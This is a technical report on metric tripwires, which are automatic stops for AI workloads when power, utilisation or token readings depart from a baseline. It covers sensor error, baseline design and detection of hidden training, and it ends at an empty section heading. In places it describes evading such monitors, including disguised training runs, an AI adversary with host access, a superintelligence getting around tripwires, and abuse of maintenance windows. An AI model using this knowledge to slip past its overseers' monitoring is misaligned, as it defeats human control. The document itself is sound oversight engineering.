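# Stopping AI workloads automatically when processing metrics depart from their baseline

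## What a metric tripwire is

A metric tripwire is an automatic rule that stops a computing job when a measurement of how the job uses its machine leaves its normal range. The measurement can be electrical power, the share of time the processors are busy, network traffic, or the number of tokens (word fragments) a language model reads and writes. The rule does not depend on what the model writes, and it stops the job without needing a person's approval. For example, if a server that normally draws 5,000 watts begins to draw 5,400, the job stops, and someone works out the reason afterwards.

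The closest published description of a metric tripwire is in the Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, which covers software that tracks a live AI system's accuracy, response times and resource use. When a reading crosses a preset limit, the software slows the system, shuts it down or switches to a backup. In one example, a medical system stops recommending diagnoses when its confidence falls below 85% or its error rate passes 2%. Those readings concern the quality of the answers. A metric tripwire uses the same mechanism but monitors only processing metrics, which measure how a job uses resources, not what it says or does.

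One advantage is that an outsider can take some of these readings. A meter on the supply cable needs no access to the model, its software or the operator's records, so someone who trusts none of them can still use it.

### The hardware and the work it does

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. A typical AI server has eight GPUs and one or two ordinary processors (CPUs). Operators connect servers into clusters, and one site may have several. Any job running on this hardware is called a workload, and the readings that the hardware and software produce while it runs are called telemetry.

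Training is the workload that produces a model. The software passes data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power draw tends to rise and fall in a rhythm. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests. In the prefill phase the model processes the request, and in the decode phase it produces the answer token by token. Users decide when to send requests, so the inference load follows their habits.

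OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines an AI agent as a model, tools through which it can act, and instructions. In terms of power use, an agent is a series of inference requests plus whatever its tools run. Often nobody knows in advance how many requests there will be.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that the NVIDIA H100, a common AI GPU, has a rated maximum of 700 watts and drew 72.5 watts when idle. Eight of them so draw between about 580 and 5,600 watts, not counting the CPUs, memory and fans. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) found that even heavy training workloads drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated maximum.

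### The five parts

A tripwire on a server with eight GPUs might stop the workload when power, which averages 5,000 watts, falls below 4,750 or rises above 5,250. This tripwire has five parts: a metric, a baseline, a threshold, a decision rule and a stop. The wattages are invented but ordinary. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes a comparable real server, with eight H100s, that trained models to classify images and to answer questions about pictures.

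The metric here is the electrical power of the whole server. Measuring it also requires choosing an aggregation level, which is the unit over which to add up or average the readings. In the real server's rack, some power units fed the server and another fed the cooling equipment on the rack door. A meter on the whole rack would include that cooling, so its reading would differ from that of a meter on the server's own outlets for the same work.

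The baseline is the range of readings expected from a workload behaving normally under stated conditions. In the example it is a single number, 5,000 watts. The rated power on the machine's label is not accurate enough to supply this number. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* reports errors of 27–37% for estimates that start from rated power. The paper's own statistical model, which predicts a server's power draw from the amount of arithmetic it performs, had an average error of 11.5%. On a 5,000-watt server that is 575 watts, more than twice the departure that the example rule tolerates. To set a band this narrow, the operator needs measurements of the particular workload on the particular machine.

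The baseline also needs to cover all the normal behaviour, as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows. Its monitor learns what declared workloads look like from one set of recordings and sets its alarm level from another. When both sets held every declared workload, the monitor missed none of 188 test episodes. When both held only decode, ordinary idling looked abnormal, and 164 of the 188 episodes began with an alarm already on. When the learning set held only decode but the alarm-level set held decode and idling, idling looked so abnormal that it raised the alarm level too high to reach, and the monitor missed all 188. Both failures came from a missing recording, not from cheating, and in the last case the monitor gave no sign of the omission.

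The threshold is how far the metric must depart from its baseline before the rule acts, here 250 watts in either direction, or five per cent. The five per cent figure isn't based on any property of AI servers. Deriving a better one takes some statistics, which this report covers later.

The decision rule is the full condition for acting. It combines the metric, baseline and threshold with an averaging time and with the length of time that the departure must last. Written out, the example rule fires when

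|P − 5,000| > 250,

where P is the server's mean power in watts over the averaging time, and when this stays true for the required duration. Duration matters more than it may seem to. New Relic's *anomaly detection*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring product, offers a choice between a signal that stays outside its band "for at least" a set time and one that leaves it "at least once in" that time. Suppose the power rises to 5,300 watts for two minutes. With the time set to five minutes, the "at least once in" version fires and the "for at least" version does not, though the metric, baseline and threshold are identical. A statement such as "stop at five per cent" therefore leaves a good deal undecided.

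The last step is the stop. Each firing of the tripwire, called a trip, may end the job, slow the chips or cut off the workload's access to other systems. Detection and stopping can be engineered separately. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes ways to slow AI chips that would work with any detector, provided that the path carrying the trigger is as well protected as the throttle itself. The path needs this protection because the adversary the paper considers may be an AI model with broad software access to its own host machine.

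### Alerts and fixed limits

Most monitoring of company computers ends in an alert, which is a message to a person. An alert can use the same metric, baseline and threshold as a tripwire, and the New Relic rules above are alert rules. A needless trip does more harm than a needless alert, because the running work is lost, not just a few minutes of somebody's time. But people ignore alerts when there are too many. FINOS's *AI System Alerting and Denial of Wallet (DoW) / Spend Monitoring*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists "alert fatigue" among the weaknesses of budget warnings.

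The same guidance recommends hard spending caps, which suspend a service automatically when the money runs out. Like a metric tripwire, a cap stops work without waiting for a person, but it has no baseline. It compares a running total with a fixed limit, regardless of how the total built up. Suppose the owner of the example server caps its energy at 120 kilowatt-hours a day, which is 5,000 watts for 24 hours. If the draw jumps to 5,400 watts at midnight, the cap takes effect after about 22 hours, whereas a five-minute deviation rule fires at 12:05 a.m. If the draw falls to 3,000 watts, the cap never takes effect, but the deviation rule still fires after five minutes.

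Some laws set limits on totals too. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* notes that United States export controls and the European Union's AI Act both use cumulative hardware resources as a stand-in for risk. A training-compute threshold of this sort counts all the arithmetic used to train a model. A developer can cross it while power draw stays steady, and crossing it brings legal duties but does not switch anything off.

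### Other uses of the word "tripwire"

In AI safety, the term "tripwire" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists tripwires among the ways a developer could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than people by limiting what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes them as tests run on the system without its knowledge, with a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. The tests could concern its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its internal processes. Bostrom included monitoring resource use for unexpected patterns in the last category, so his original list already covered metric tripwires, though only in passing.

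He thought tripwires were worthwhile during development but doubted that they would contain a full superintelligence, which might find ways around any that people devised. He also pointed out that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers switch the system back on after it fires, which is equally true of a 5,000-watt server.

The word has since gained a second meaning in policy. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses it for a capability that would make an AI model dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. One of his candidates is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire is part of what he calls an if-then commitment. If a model has the capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay deployment or further development. Developers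 test whether a model has the capability, and Karnofsky suggests designing those tests around "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

A metric tripwire responds to what a machine is doing now, whereas a capability tripwire responds to what a model could do if someone asked. A model can acquire a dangerous ability while its server's power draw stays at 5,000 watts, and a broken fan can set off a metric tripwire even if the server's model is harmless. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) has separate entries for capability thresholds, limits on training compute and the monitoring of workloads at the data centre.

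Programmers may also know the word from OpenAI's software for building agents, where a tripwire halts the run when a check on an agent's input or output fails. The example in the documentation checks for users who want their mathematics homework done. Unlike such checks, a metric tripwire never reads content.

### What the operator hopes to catch

An operator might install a metric tripwire to catch several kinds of event. One is unauthorised training, in which a cluster that is supposed to be answering requests is building a new model instead. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that, in simulated site-level power, detected at least 96% of training runs against a declared inference workload, with false alarms in 1% of cases, when the operator made no attempt to hide the training. The method looks for the rhythm of training, so these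 figures don't apply to a rule that watches only the average level of power, which uses much less of the signal.

Metric tripwires also target hijacked hardware. An intruder may use someone else's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, or flood a paid AI service with requests to run up the owner's bill, an attack known as "denial of wallet". A runaway agent can produce a similar bill without an intruder, for instance by repeating the same step endlessly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends learning a baseline for each deployment from the agent's mix of tools, rate of activity and costs, and using departures from it to flag loops and actions outside the agent's role. Some of the data this approach would record, such as the arguments an agent passes to its tools, is content, which a metric tripwire does not use.

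A hardware fault can also trip the rule. If the example server's eight GPUs account for 4,000 of its 5,000 watts, each draws 500. If one fails and drops to the H100's idle level, the total falls by about 430 watts, enough to leave the band. A false alarm is a trip when nothing the rule was meant to catch has happened, and a missed event is one the rule was meant to catch but that causes no trip. The failed GPU is therefore a correct detection for an operator worried about broken hardware, but a false alarm for one who cares only about intruders.

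Behind all these hopes lies one short argument:

1. Harmful activity changes the workload's use of resources by more than the threshold, and for long enough to fire the rule.
2. Normal activity seldom changes it that much for that long.
3. Therefore, a departure from the baseline is evidence of harmful activity.

The argument can be expressed as a ratio, L, which is the probability of a departure when something harmful is happening divided by the probability of a departure when nothing harmful is happening. The first premise implies that the numerator is large, and the second implies that the denominator is small. A departure is strong evidence of harm if L is 100 and no evidence if L is 1. Even a large L does not justify an automatic stop by itself, because the decision also depends on how rare the harm is and how disruptive it is to interrupt harmless work.

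Neither of these premises about real machines is safe to assume, so later sections test both. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) measured one NVIDIA L40S, a smaller GPU than the H100, under several workloads. It drew 44.6 watts when idle and 87.2 watts when running a stand-in for a cryptocurrency miner. Power nearly doubled, as expected under the first premise, but an extra 43 watts would be less than one per cent of the example server's total. A real miner might well load the chip harder than this stand-in did. Under a workload that imitated data theft, power fell to 33.6 watts, only 11 watts below idle.

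The same measurements also count against the second premise. By far the largest change came when the GPU began a legitimate training workload and its power rose from 44.6 to 348.9 watts. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud service, treats a reading beyond the acceptable deviation as a possible sign of changed data, a deteriorating model or bias. These are reasons to investigate, and the guidance does not list an attack among them.

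## Which metrics can be watched, and how accurate they are

An operator can take readings from the chip, the building that houses it or the service that the workload provides. A rule that stops a workload when a metric departs from its baseline by five per cent needs an instrument whose error is well below five per cent. The most convenient power reading on an AI server is not always that accurate.

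### Readings from the chip

Software reads an NVIDIA GPU's sensors and counters through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The command-line tool nvidia-smi uses the same library, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second to test whether they could be used to detect training. The descriptions below follow NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi.

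| Reading | What the number reports | Time it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip | 1/6 second to 1 second, depending on the model |
| Memory utilisation | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory | 1/6 second to 1 second |
| Memory used | Megabytes of GPU memory in use | The moment of reading |
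| Power | Watts drawn by the whole GPU board | The last second, by default on an H100 |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius at the core | The moment of reading |
| Processor clock | Speed of the arithmetic units, in megahertz | The moment of reading |
| Memory clock | Speed of the memory, in megahertz | The moment of reading |
| Traffic out | Megabytes per second leaving the GPU | The last 20 milliseconds |
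| Traffic in | Megabytes per second reaching the GPU | The last 20 milliseconds |

Both readings measure traffic over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, so they do not show data leaving the building. Each reading also covers so little time that a monitor polling once a second misses 98% of each second.

Some of these numbers change when the workload does not. Utilisation can read high while the driver starts up, because the chip is clearing errors from its memory. On machines that manage GPU memory as part of system memory, the memory reading can stay high after a program has ended. Clock speeds fall when the chip overheats or reaches its power limit, so a blocked air vent can look like a change in the workload.

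### Readings from the building and the service

A facility meter measures the electricity entering a server, a rack or a whole site. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated laboratory meter on the four power supplies of a server with four H100s, and recorded a value every 100 milliseconds. The meter's stated accuracy is 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range. With the settings in that experiment, that would be about 10 watts on the 5,000-watt example server, well within the 250-watt allowance. Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues (2023) note that physical meters are expensive, hard to install on a large scale, and unable to measure services separately. If two jobs share a server, the meter gives only their combined power.

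Routers at the edge of a site count the bytes that pass through them. This count is the most direct reading for an operator worried about stolen data, and none of the nine chip readings can replace it.

The software that serves a model can count requests, tokens and tool calls, measure how long each answer takes (its latency), and multiply usage by price to get the spend. These metrics have no physical error because they are counts and not sensor readings, but the operator still has to choose what to count. One request that uses 10,000 tokens and a hundred requests that use 100 each produce the same token total but very different request rates. If nine answers take one second each and a tenth takes 31, the mean latency is four seconds, even though no answer took that long or close to it.

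Service readings also cover only work that passes through the service. A cryptocurrency miner on the same GPU draws power but produces no tokens, so service readings change only if it slows the model down. Requests sent with a stolen password raise the token count at once but may barely change power use on a busy server. An outsider has to trust the operator's software to supply service readings.

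### What "utilisation" measures

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the sample period in which one or more kernels, the routines that run on a GPU, were executing. It doesn't measure how hard the chip is working. A large GPU has over a hundred processing units, called multiprocessors, and the reading is 100% whether a kernel keeps one or all of them busy for the whole period.

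The share of a GPU's multiprocessors in use, and the power it draws, can change greatly while utilisation stays at 100%. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) describes a test program that could occupy 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the multiprocessors on an RTX 3090, a gaming card. Each setting produced a distinct level of power, up to the card's limit of 420 watts, but utilisation by NVIDIA's definition was 100% at all six.

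A tripwire on utilisation could therefore miss a change from almost no work to the chip's maximum. If the baseline is already 100%, the reading also cannot rise above it to trigger a stop. On an idle GPU, the tripwire could raise a false alarm, because a trivial program that runs continuously takes the reading from 0 to 100%.

In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used finer counters to study 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer. One counter averages activity over all the multiprocessors. Others give the share of time in which particular circuits were active, such as the tensor units that carry out much of the arithmetic in AI. The multiprocessor counter includes time spent waiting for memory, so it too can overstate the work done. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems*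 (2026) reports that workloads with similar utilisation can draw different amounts of power because they perform different operations, so an operator who cares about power has to measure it directly.

### The error in a power reading

Most recent NVIDIA GPUs measure their own power with a small resistor in the supply line. Dividing the voltage across the resistor by its resistance gives the current, and multiplying that by the supply voltage gives the power. If the resistance differs from its nominal value by a few per cent, every power reading is wrong by about the same percentage.

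Yang, Adámek and Armour tested more than 70 GPUs and compared the readings of about 20 with an external meter. In most cases the error was within about ±5%, whereas NVIDIA's documentation at the time claimed ±5 watts. On a GPU drawing 700 watts, five per cent is 35 watts. (The paper's summary says 30 watts, and one passage prints "35%" where the arithmetic gives 35 watts.)

Later papers repeat the ±5% figure but disagree about its source. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* also contrasts ±5% with a claim by NVIDIA of ±5 watts, while *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* attributes the ±5% to NVIDIA's own documentation. Both cite earlier work for the figure rather than measuring it again. The power entries in NVIDIA's current manual give no accuracy figure.

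What five per cent does to a tripwire depends on where the baseline came from. Yang and colleagues found an almost perfectly straight-line relation between reported and true power on each card, so to a good approximation

reported power = g × true power,

where g is a fixed number for that card, usually between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose true power rises from P₀ to P₁. The reported change, as a fraction of the baseline, is

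(gP₁ − gP₀) / gP₀ = (P₁ − P₀) / P₀,

and g has cancelled out. A card that reads five per cent high still reports a five per cent rise as five per cent, provided that the same card supplied the baseline. What remains is the scatter between repeated measurements. In one series on an RTX 3090 its standard deviation settled at about 0.5% once the test had run for long enough.

If the baseline comes from any other instrument, g does not cancel. In the example server, the eight GPUs draw 4,000 of the 5,000 watts. Suppose the monitor adds the GPUs' own readings to an exact figure for everything else, and all eight GPUs read five per cent high. The monitor then reports 5,200 watts. If the 5,000-watt baseline came from a wall meter, a real rise of about 48 watts in GPU power is enough to trip the rule, while a real fall has to reach about 430 watts. If the operator then moves the job to a second server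 whose GPUs all read five per cent low, the reported figure drops by 400 watts to 4,800, although the work and the true power are unchanged.

In the worst case, all eight GPUs' errors are 25 watts in the same direction, and the total is 200 watts out. If each error were in a random direction, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be about 71 watts out (25 × √8). Yang and colleagues say that errors may average out over many GPUs, but that nothing guarantees it. A five per cent threshold therefore makes sense only if the operator measures a new baseline whenever a GPU, a meter or a server changes.

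Assuming an exact figure for everything else was also optimistic. Intel processors report their own power and that of the main memory through an interface called RAPL, and *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* puts RAPL's error at ±2 watts for 95% of readings. Neither RAPL nor the GPU sensors measure the power used by the server's fans or lost in its power supplies.

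### Reported power against the wall

Rahman and Tajdari compared the two kinds of power reading directly, though only on a single desktop computer with an RTX 5080 gaming card and a consumer smart plug. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings, one second apart, from 49 workloads. Thirteen were ordinary, among them idling, training and cryptocurrency mining. The other 36 came from attempts to disguise training as something else. With G for the power that the GPU reported and W for the power at the wall, both in watts, the best-fitting lines were:

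- ordinary workloads: W = 0.97 G + 76.1
- all workloads: W = 1.50 G + 42.7

For ordinary workloads, each extra watt the GPU reported came with an extra 0.97 watts at the wall, and the 76 watts are the power drawn by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari take the slope of 0.97 as confirmation that the GPU's readings are accurate, but it should be slightly above 1 because power supplies lose some energy as heat. The card may read a few per cent high, the plug may read low, or small differences in timing may have lowered the slope. The result cannot rule out a five per cent error.

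The wall reading includes the CPU's power, which the GPU's sensor does not measure, so the slope of 1.50 does not mean that the sensor was off by 50%. Several of the disguises kept the CPU busy, and during those runs the wall reading exceeded the GPU's by 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary training and scientific work. When the GPU reports 300 watts, the line fitted to ordinary workloads predicts 367 watts at the wall, and the line fitted to all workloads predicts 493.

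Even among the ordinary workloads, the line's typical error was 38 watts, about a tenth of 367 watts, so a GPU reading cannot replace a wall reading in a five per cent rule. An operator with both readings can watch the gap between them, which grows when the CPU takes on unexpected work.

### What happens between readings

NVIDIA's sensors deliver a new power value about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on a faster external meter. The period each value covers depends on the chip and the setting. Yang and colleagues found that on the A100, the H100's predecessor, each value averages only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When they ran the same short program repeatedly, they got readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which 25 milliseconds the sensor had sampled. Their abstract extends this finding to the H100, but in their detailed results it applies only to the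 H100's "instant" setting. The H100's default reading is an average over a full second.

Partial sampling can also make the readings show a change that never happened. Yang and colleagues gave an A100 a regular load that switched between high and low power about every 100 milliseconds. The reported power drifted up and down because the cycle was not exactly 100 milliseconds long, so the sensor kept sampling a different part of it. This effect is called aliasing, and a training job that repeats at a steady interval could cause it too. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* also measured delays and aliasing in the sensors of two AMD accelerators.

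A driver update or a changed setting can also shift the power readings of a workload that has not changed. On many NVIDIA GPUs, driver version 530 shortened the averaging time of the standard power reading from one second to 100 milliseconds, and later versions restored the one-second average. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, the "average" setting covers only the GPU, while the "instant" setting includes the CPU.

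A cumulative energy counter avoids most of the gaps. It keeps a running total of the energy used, and the monitor calculates average power by dividing the increase between two readings by the time between them. If the GPUs in the example server use 240,000 joules in a minute, they drew 4,000 watts on average. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on this counter because one-second averages are too coarse for short periods of decoding. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, used it to monitor 52 working servers, each with four H100s, once a minute for four weeks.

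The counter does not correct the resistor's error, and a long interval still hides short events. A burst of 1,000 extra watts must last 15 seconds to raise a one-minute average by 250 watts. If the example server alternated between 4,000 and 6,000 watts every half-second, its one-minute average would stay at 5,000 watts and the rule would never fire.

### The cost of looking closer

Rahman and Tajdari report that reading the nine NVML values does not measurably slow the workload and needs no special configuration. They contrast this with Nsight Compute, a tool that programmers use to examine individual kernels in detail. They put its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, citing WAVE, an earlier system that identifies inference workloads from such data. At those rates, a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. That is too slow for a production service, so this kind of profiling suits occasional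 inspection rather than continuous monitoring that stops workloads automatically.

Finer counters can be collected during routine monitoring, which makes the choice less stark than those figures suggest. The counters that Cankur and colleagues analysed, including tensor activity and traffic between GPUs, came from production jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer, where administrators record them every ten seconds and users cannot change the rate. For an automatic stop that depends on distinguishing a busy chip from one that is barely working, these counters are a better choice than utilisation, although a burst shorter than ten seconds may fall between two samples.

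## What a usable baseline requires

Before a tripwire can use a reading, however accurate, the operator has to decide what the reading should be. In the running example, the expected reading is 5,000 watts. The operator could set that number by averaging a test run, averaging the past week, predicting the power from how busy the server is, or checking what similar servers are drawing. On a busy afternoon, these four methods can give four different answers.

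### Four kinds of baseline

A fixed baseline, such as the 5,000-watt figure, is an average from a test period that stays the same until someone replaces it. It is simple to audit, and nobody can shift it by gradually changing the workload. But it fails when normal work changes. For example, if the service gains users, power rises above the band and stays there.

A rolling baseline is an average of recent history, such as the last seven days, so it adjusts to gradual growth. It also adjusts to harmful changes if they are slow. It works poorly for workloads that cycle. A server that draws 6,000 watts for half of each day and 4,000 watts for the other half has a seven-day average of 5,000 watts, so its power is always outside the five per cent band.

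A conditional baseline predicts the reading from known circumstances, such as the number of requests, the phase of training and the temperature. It can handle a daily cycle because the predicted power rises and falls with the load. It fails when the relation between load and power changes, or when the harmful event works by changing the load. If someone uses a stolen password to flood the service with requests, the predicted power rises along with the real power, so the two still match.

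A peer-based baseline compares a machine with others doing the same job at the same time. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies this to a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs that trained a large language model. Sixty servers ran one training job. For each of ten GPU failures, Lablup, which supplies the cluster's management software, could therefore compare the faulty server with the other 59. In one failure, the faulty server's interrupts (signals from devices to the processor) fell from about 300,000 every 30 seconds to between 70,000 and 100,000, while the other servers' counts held steady. The metric that stood out most differed from failure to failure, even between two similar failures on the same server.

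Peer comparison fails when all the machines go wrong together. On the same cluster, starting a training job once took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. No single server's storage traffic looked unusual, because the problem was in the storage system that all sixty servers shared. An intruder who started the same program on every server at once would be just as hard to detect by comparing servers.

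### How much healthy machines vary

Two GPUs of the same model run the same program at slightly different speeds and power levels. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres. Times differed between GPUs by 1.64–14.04%, depending on the hardware and where it ran. When one typical GPU repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times, its times varied by 0.98–6.46%. On A100s, the variation in timing came with a difference of about 500 megahertz in clock speed and 140 watts in power. Two differences of that size in the same direction would take the example server out of its band.

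Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured power in more detail, though on GPUs that are now old. They calculated variation by discarding outliers and dividing the remaining range by the median. Power varied by 2% for a large matrix multiplication on AMD GPUs. It varied by 24% when one NVIDIA V100 trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, and by 104% when four shared the training. A range of 24% puts some healthy GPUs about 12% from the middle, more than twice what the example rule allows.

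The power limit is part of the explanation. Matrix multiplication pushes a V100 to its 300-watt limit, and the chip then lowers its clock speed to stay below it. On one cluster, every GPU ran within 5 watts of the limit, but speed still varied by 9%. ResNet-50 rarely reaches the limit, so the limit doesn't keep its power readings close together. Some of the 104% may also come from measurement, because three-quarters of the program's kernels last less than two milliseconds and the profiler samples at most once a millisecond.

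The differences between GPUs persist. Sinha and colleagues got consistent results on different days and at different hours, and eight of the ten slowest GPUs in the multiplication test were also outliers with ResNet-50. *GEM* (2026) reports that the same GPUs also stayed slowest and fastest in language-model inference whatever the batch size (the number of requests processed together), although the gap grew with larger batches. An operator can therefore remove much of this variation by giving each server its own baseline. If one server normally draws three per cent less power than its peers, the rule should compare it with that lower figure.

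Variation over the day can be much smaller. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on about 16,000 GPUs, reports that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' voltage and clock speed. The paper gives no matching figure for power. If power also varied by 2%, this daily temperature change alone would use up 100 of the example's 250 watts.

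Within a training run the swings are far larger, because the GPUs all pause at the end of each step to exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth these swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. A baseline for such a workload makes sense only as an average over several steps, and even that average varies. In a run that Golden and colleagues measured on more than 64,000 GPUs, the median step took 19.3 seconds and one in twenty took longer than 21.6 seconds. A one-minute average from that run would include three step endings, or sometimes four. If each ending cut the example server's power by 4,000 watts for one second, a fourth ending would lower the average by 67 watts.

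Training jobs also pause to save checkpoints, copies of the model that let the job restart after a failure. On the cluster Lablup studied, GPU utilisation stayed above 99% during stable training except for brief dips about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, when the servers saved a checkpoint. A two-hour test run might contain no checkpoint, and the first one in production would then look abnormal.

During inference, a GPU's power draw depends on the phase. Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, ran a language model on an AMD MI300X, a GPU rated at 750 watts, and found that power was close to the rating during prefill and below it during decode. If users start sending longer documents, the GPU does more prefill, and power can rise even if the number of requests stays the same. Power readings also depend on the averaging time. Power looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds, but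 one-millisecond averages repeatedly exceeded 750 watts. The baseline and the live readings therefore need the same averaging time, or ordinary peaks will look like departures from the baseline.

*AGFT* (2025), a paper on tuning GPU clock speeds, examines records from a language-model service on Microsoft Azure in 2023 and 2024. Input sizes varied unpredictably from hour to hour, and the general pattern of use changed between the two years. The paper concludes that a power model fitted to past load soon becomes outdated.

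Agents are probably the hardest case, because the amount of work depends on the task. A hypothetical agent might need 4 model requests to correct a spelling mistake and 400 to trace a bug through a large program, so the average of 202 describes neither task. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* calls for a separate baseline for each agent, built from measures such as the number of reasoning steps and how often the agent picks each tool. It gives no figures for how much healthy agents vary, so operators have to find that out for themselves.

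### Recording the reference period

The operator calculates the baseline from a reference period, which must be free of the events that the rule should catch. If a cryptocurrency miner was already running during that period, the baseline includes its power use. Power readings alone cannot show whether this happened, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a list of every program that ran on the server.

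Cleaning can also remove too much. Cankur and colleagues, studying a month of jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer, removed jobs submitted by staff (often tests or maintenance), jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs with average utilisation below 1%. Those exclusions suit a study of how scientists use the machine, but they would be a mistake in a tripwire's baseline. Staff will still run maintenance jobs after the rule goes live, and those jobs will look abnormal. It is safer to keep such jobs in the reference period and label them.

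The baseline period must also be long enough to cover the cycles in the work. In its advice on detecting drift, AWS recommends covering peak hours, off-peak hours and seasonal variation. Cankur and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat one month as representative. A month includes every weekday at least four times, but it misses seasonal changes, such as the difference in cooling fan load between March and July.

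A baseline applies only to the hardware and software that produced it. A replacement GPU has its own sensor error, power draw and speed. Software can matter as much. Lablup cites one correction to mismatched number formats that sped up training by 13.7%. Test results from a few machines may not hold for many. When the same project went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, until engineers retuned the software. On Perlmutter, average utilisation was 47–48% for jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs, but the median for the largest jobs was about 20%.

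Finally, the operator needs a record of planned changes. Lablup's cluster trained its model on progressively longer texts, and the usual gap between checkpoints rose from 133.5 minutes to 199, then fell to 81.5. Meta's engineers doubled the batch size twice during the Llama 3 run and later lengthened the model's input in six stages. The job also stopped 466 times over 54 days, including 47 planned stops for reasons such as firmware upgrades. When the whole job starts, stops or waits, power across the site can change by tens of megawatts.

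With a record of these changes, the operator can switch to the right baseline in advance or suspend the rule for a known period. But anyone who can add an entry for "maintenance, 2 a.m. to 4 a.m." can then run any workload in those two hours without triggering the tripwire, so the people who run the workloads should not be able to edit the record alone.

### A conditional baseline worked through

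All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the example server answers requests, and that a month of measurements fits the formula

P̂ = 2,000 + 30r + 8(T − 25),

where P̂ is the predicted power in watts, r is the number of requests per second and T is the temperature of the incoming air in degrees Celsius. The last term allows for the fans, which work harder in warm air. At 100 requests per second and 25 degrees, the prediction is the familiar 5,000 watts.

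One afternoon requests rise to 130 per second and the air warms to 30 degrees. The server draws 6,000 watts, 20% more than usual. The formula gives

P̂ = 2,000 + 3,900 + 40 = 5,940 watts.

The residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction, is 60 watts here. That is one per cent of the prediction, so a five per cent rule applied to the residual does not trigger. The fixed rule would have stopped the server much earlier, when requests passed about 108 per second.

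The conditional baseline can also reveal events that the fixed one misses. Suppose that at night, with the air back at 25 degrees, requests fall to 60 per second and predicted power falls to 3,800 watts. If the meter still reads 5,000 watts, the fixed rule does nothing, because 5,000 is its baseline. The conditional baseline gives a residual of 1,200 watts, or 32% of the prediction, which shows that something other than users' requests is keeping the hardware busy.

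For a training server, the operator would use the phase of training instead of the request count, fitting separate predictions for ordinary steps, saving checkpoints and loading data at the start.

A 1% residual is optimistic. The model in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* had an average error of 11.5%, though it lacked a month of readings from the same server. The formula also assumes that requests stay similar. If longer documents raise the power needed for each request per second from 30 watts to 33, then 100 requests per second draw 5,300 watts against a prediction of 5,000, and the rule stops harmless work. Counting input and output tokens separately would help, since prefill and decode draw different amounts of power. The workload must not be able to alter the counts, because a program that can inflate the request count can raise the prediction to cover whatever power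 it draws.

### The objection that a healthy baseline may not exist

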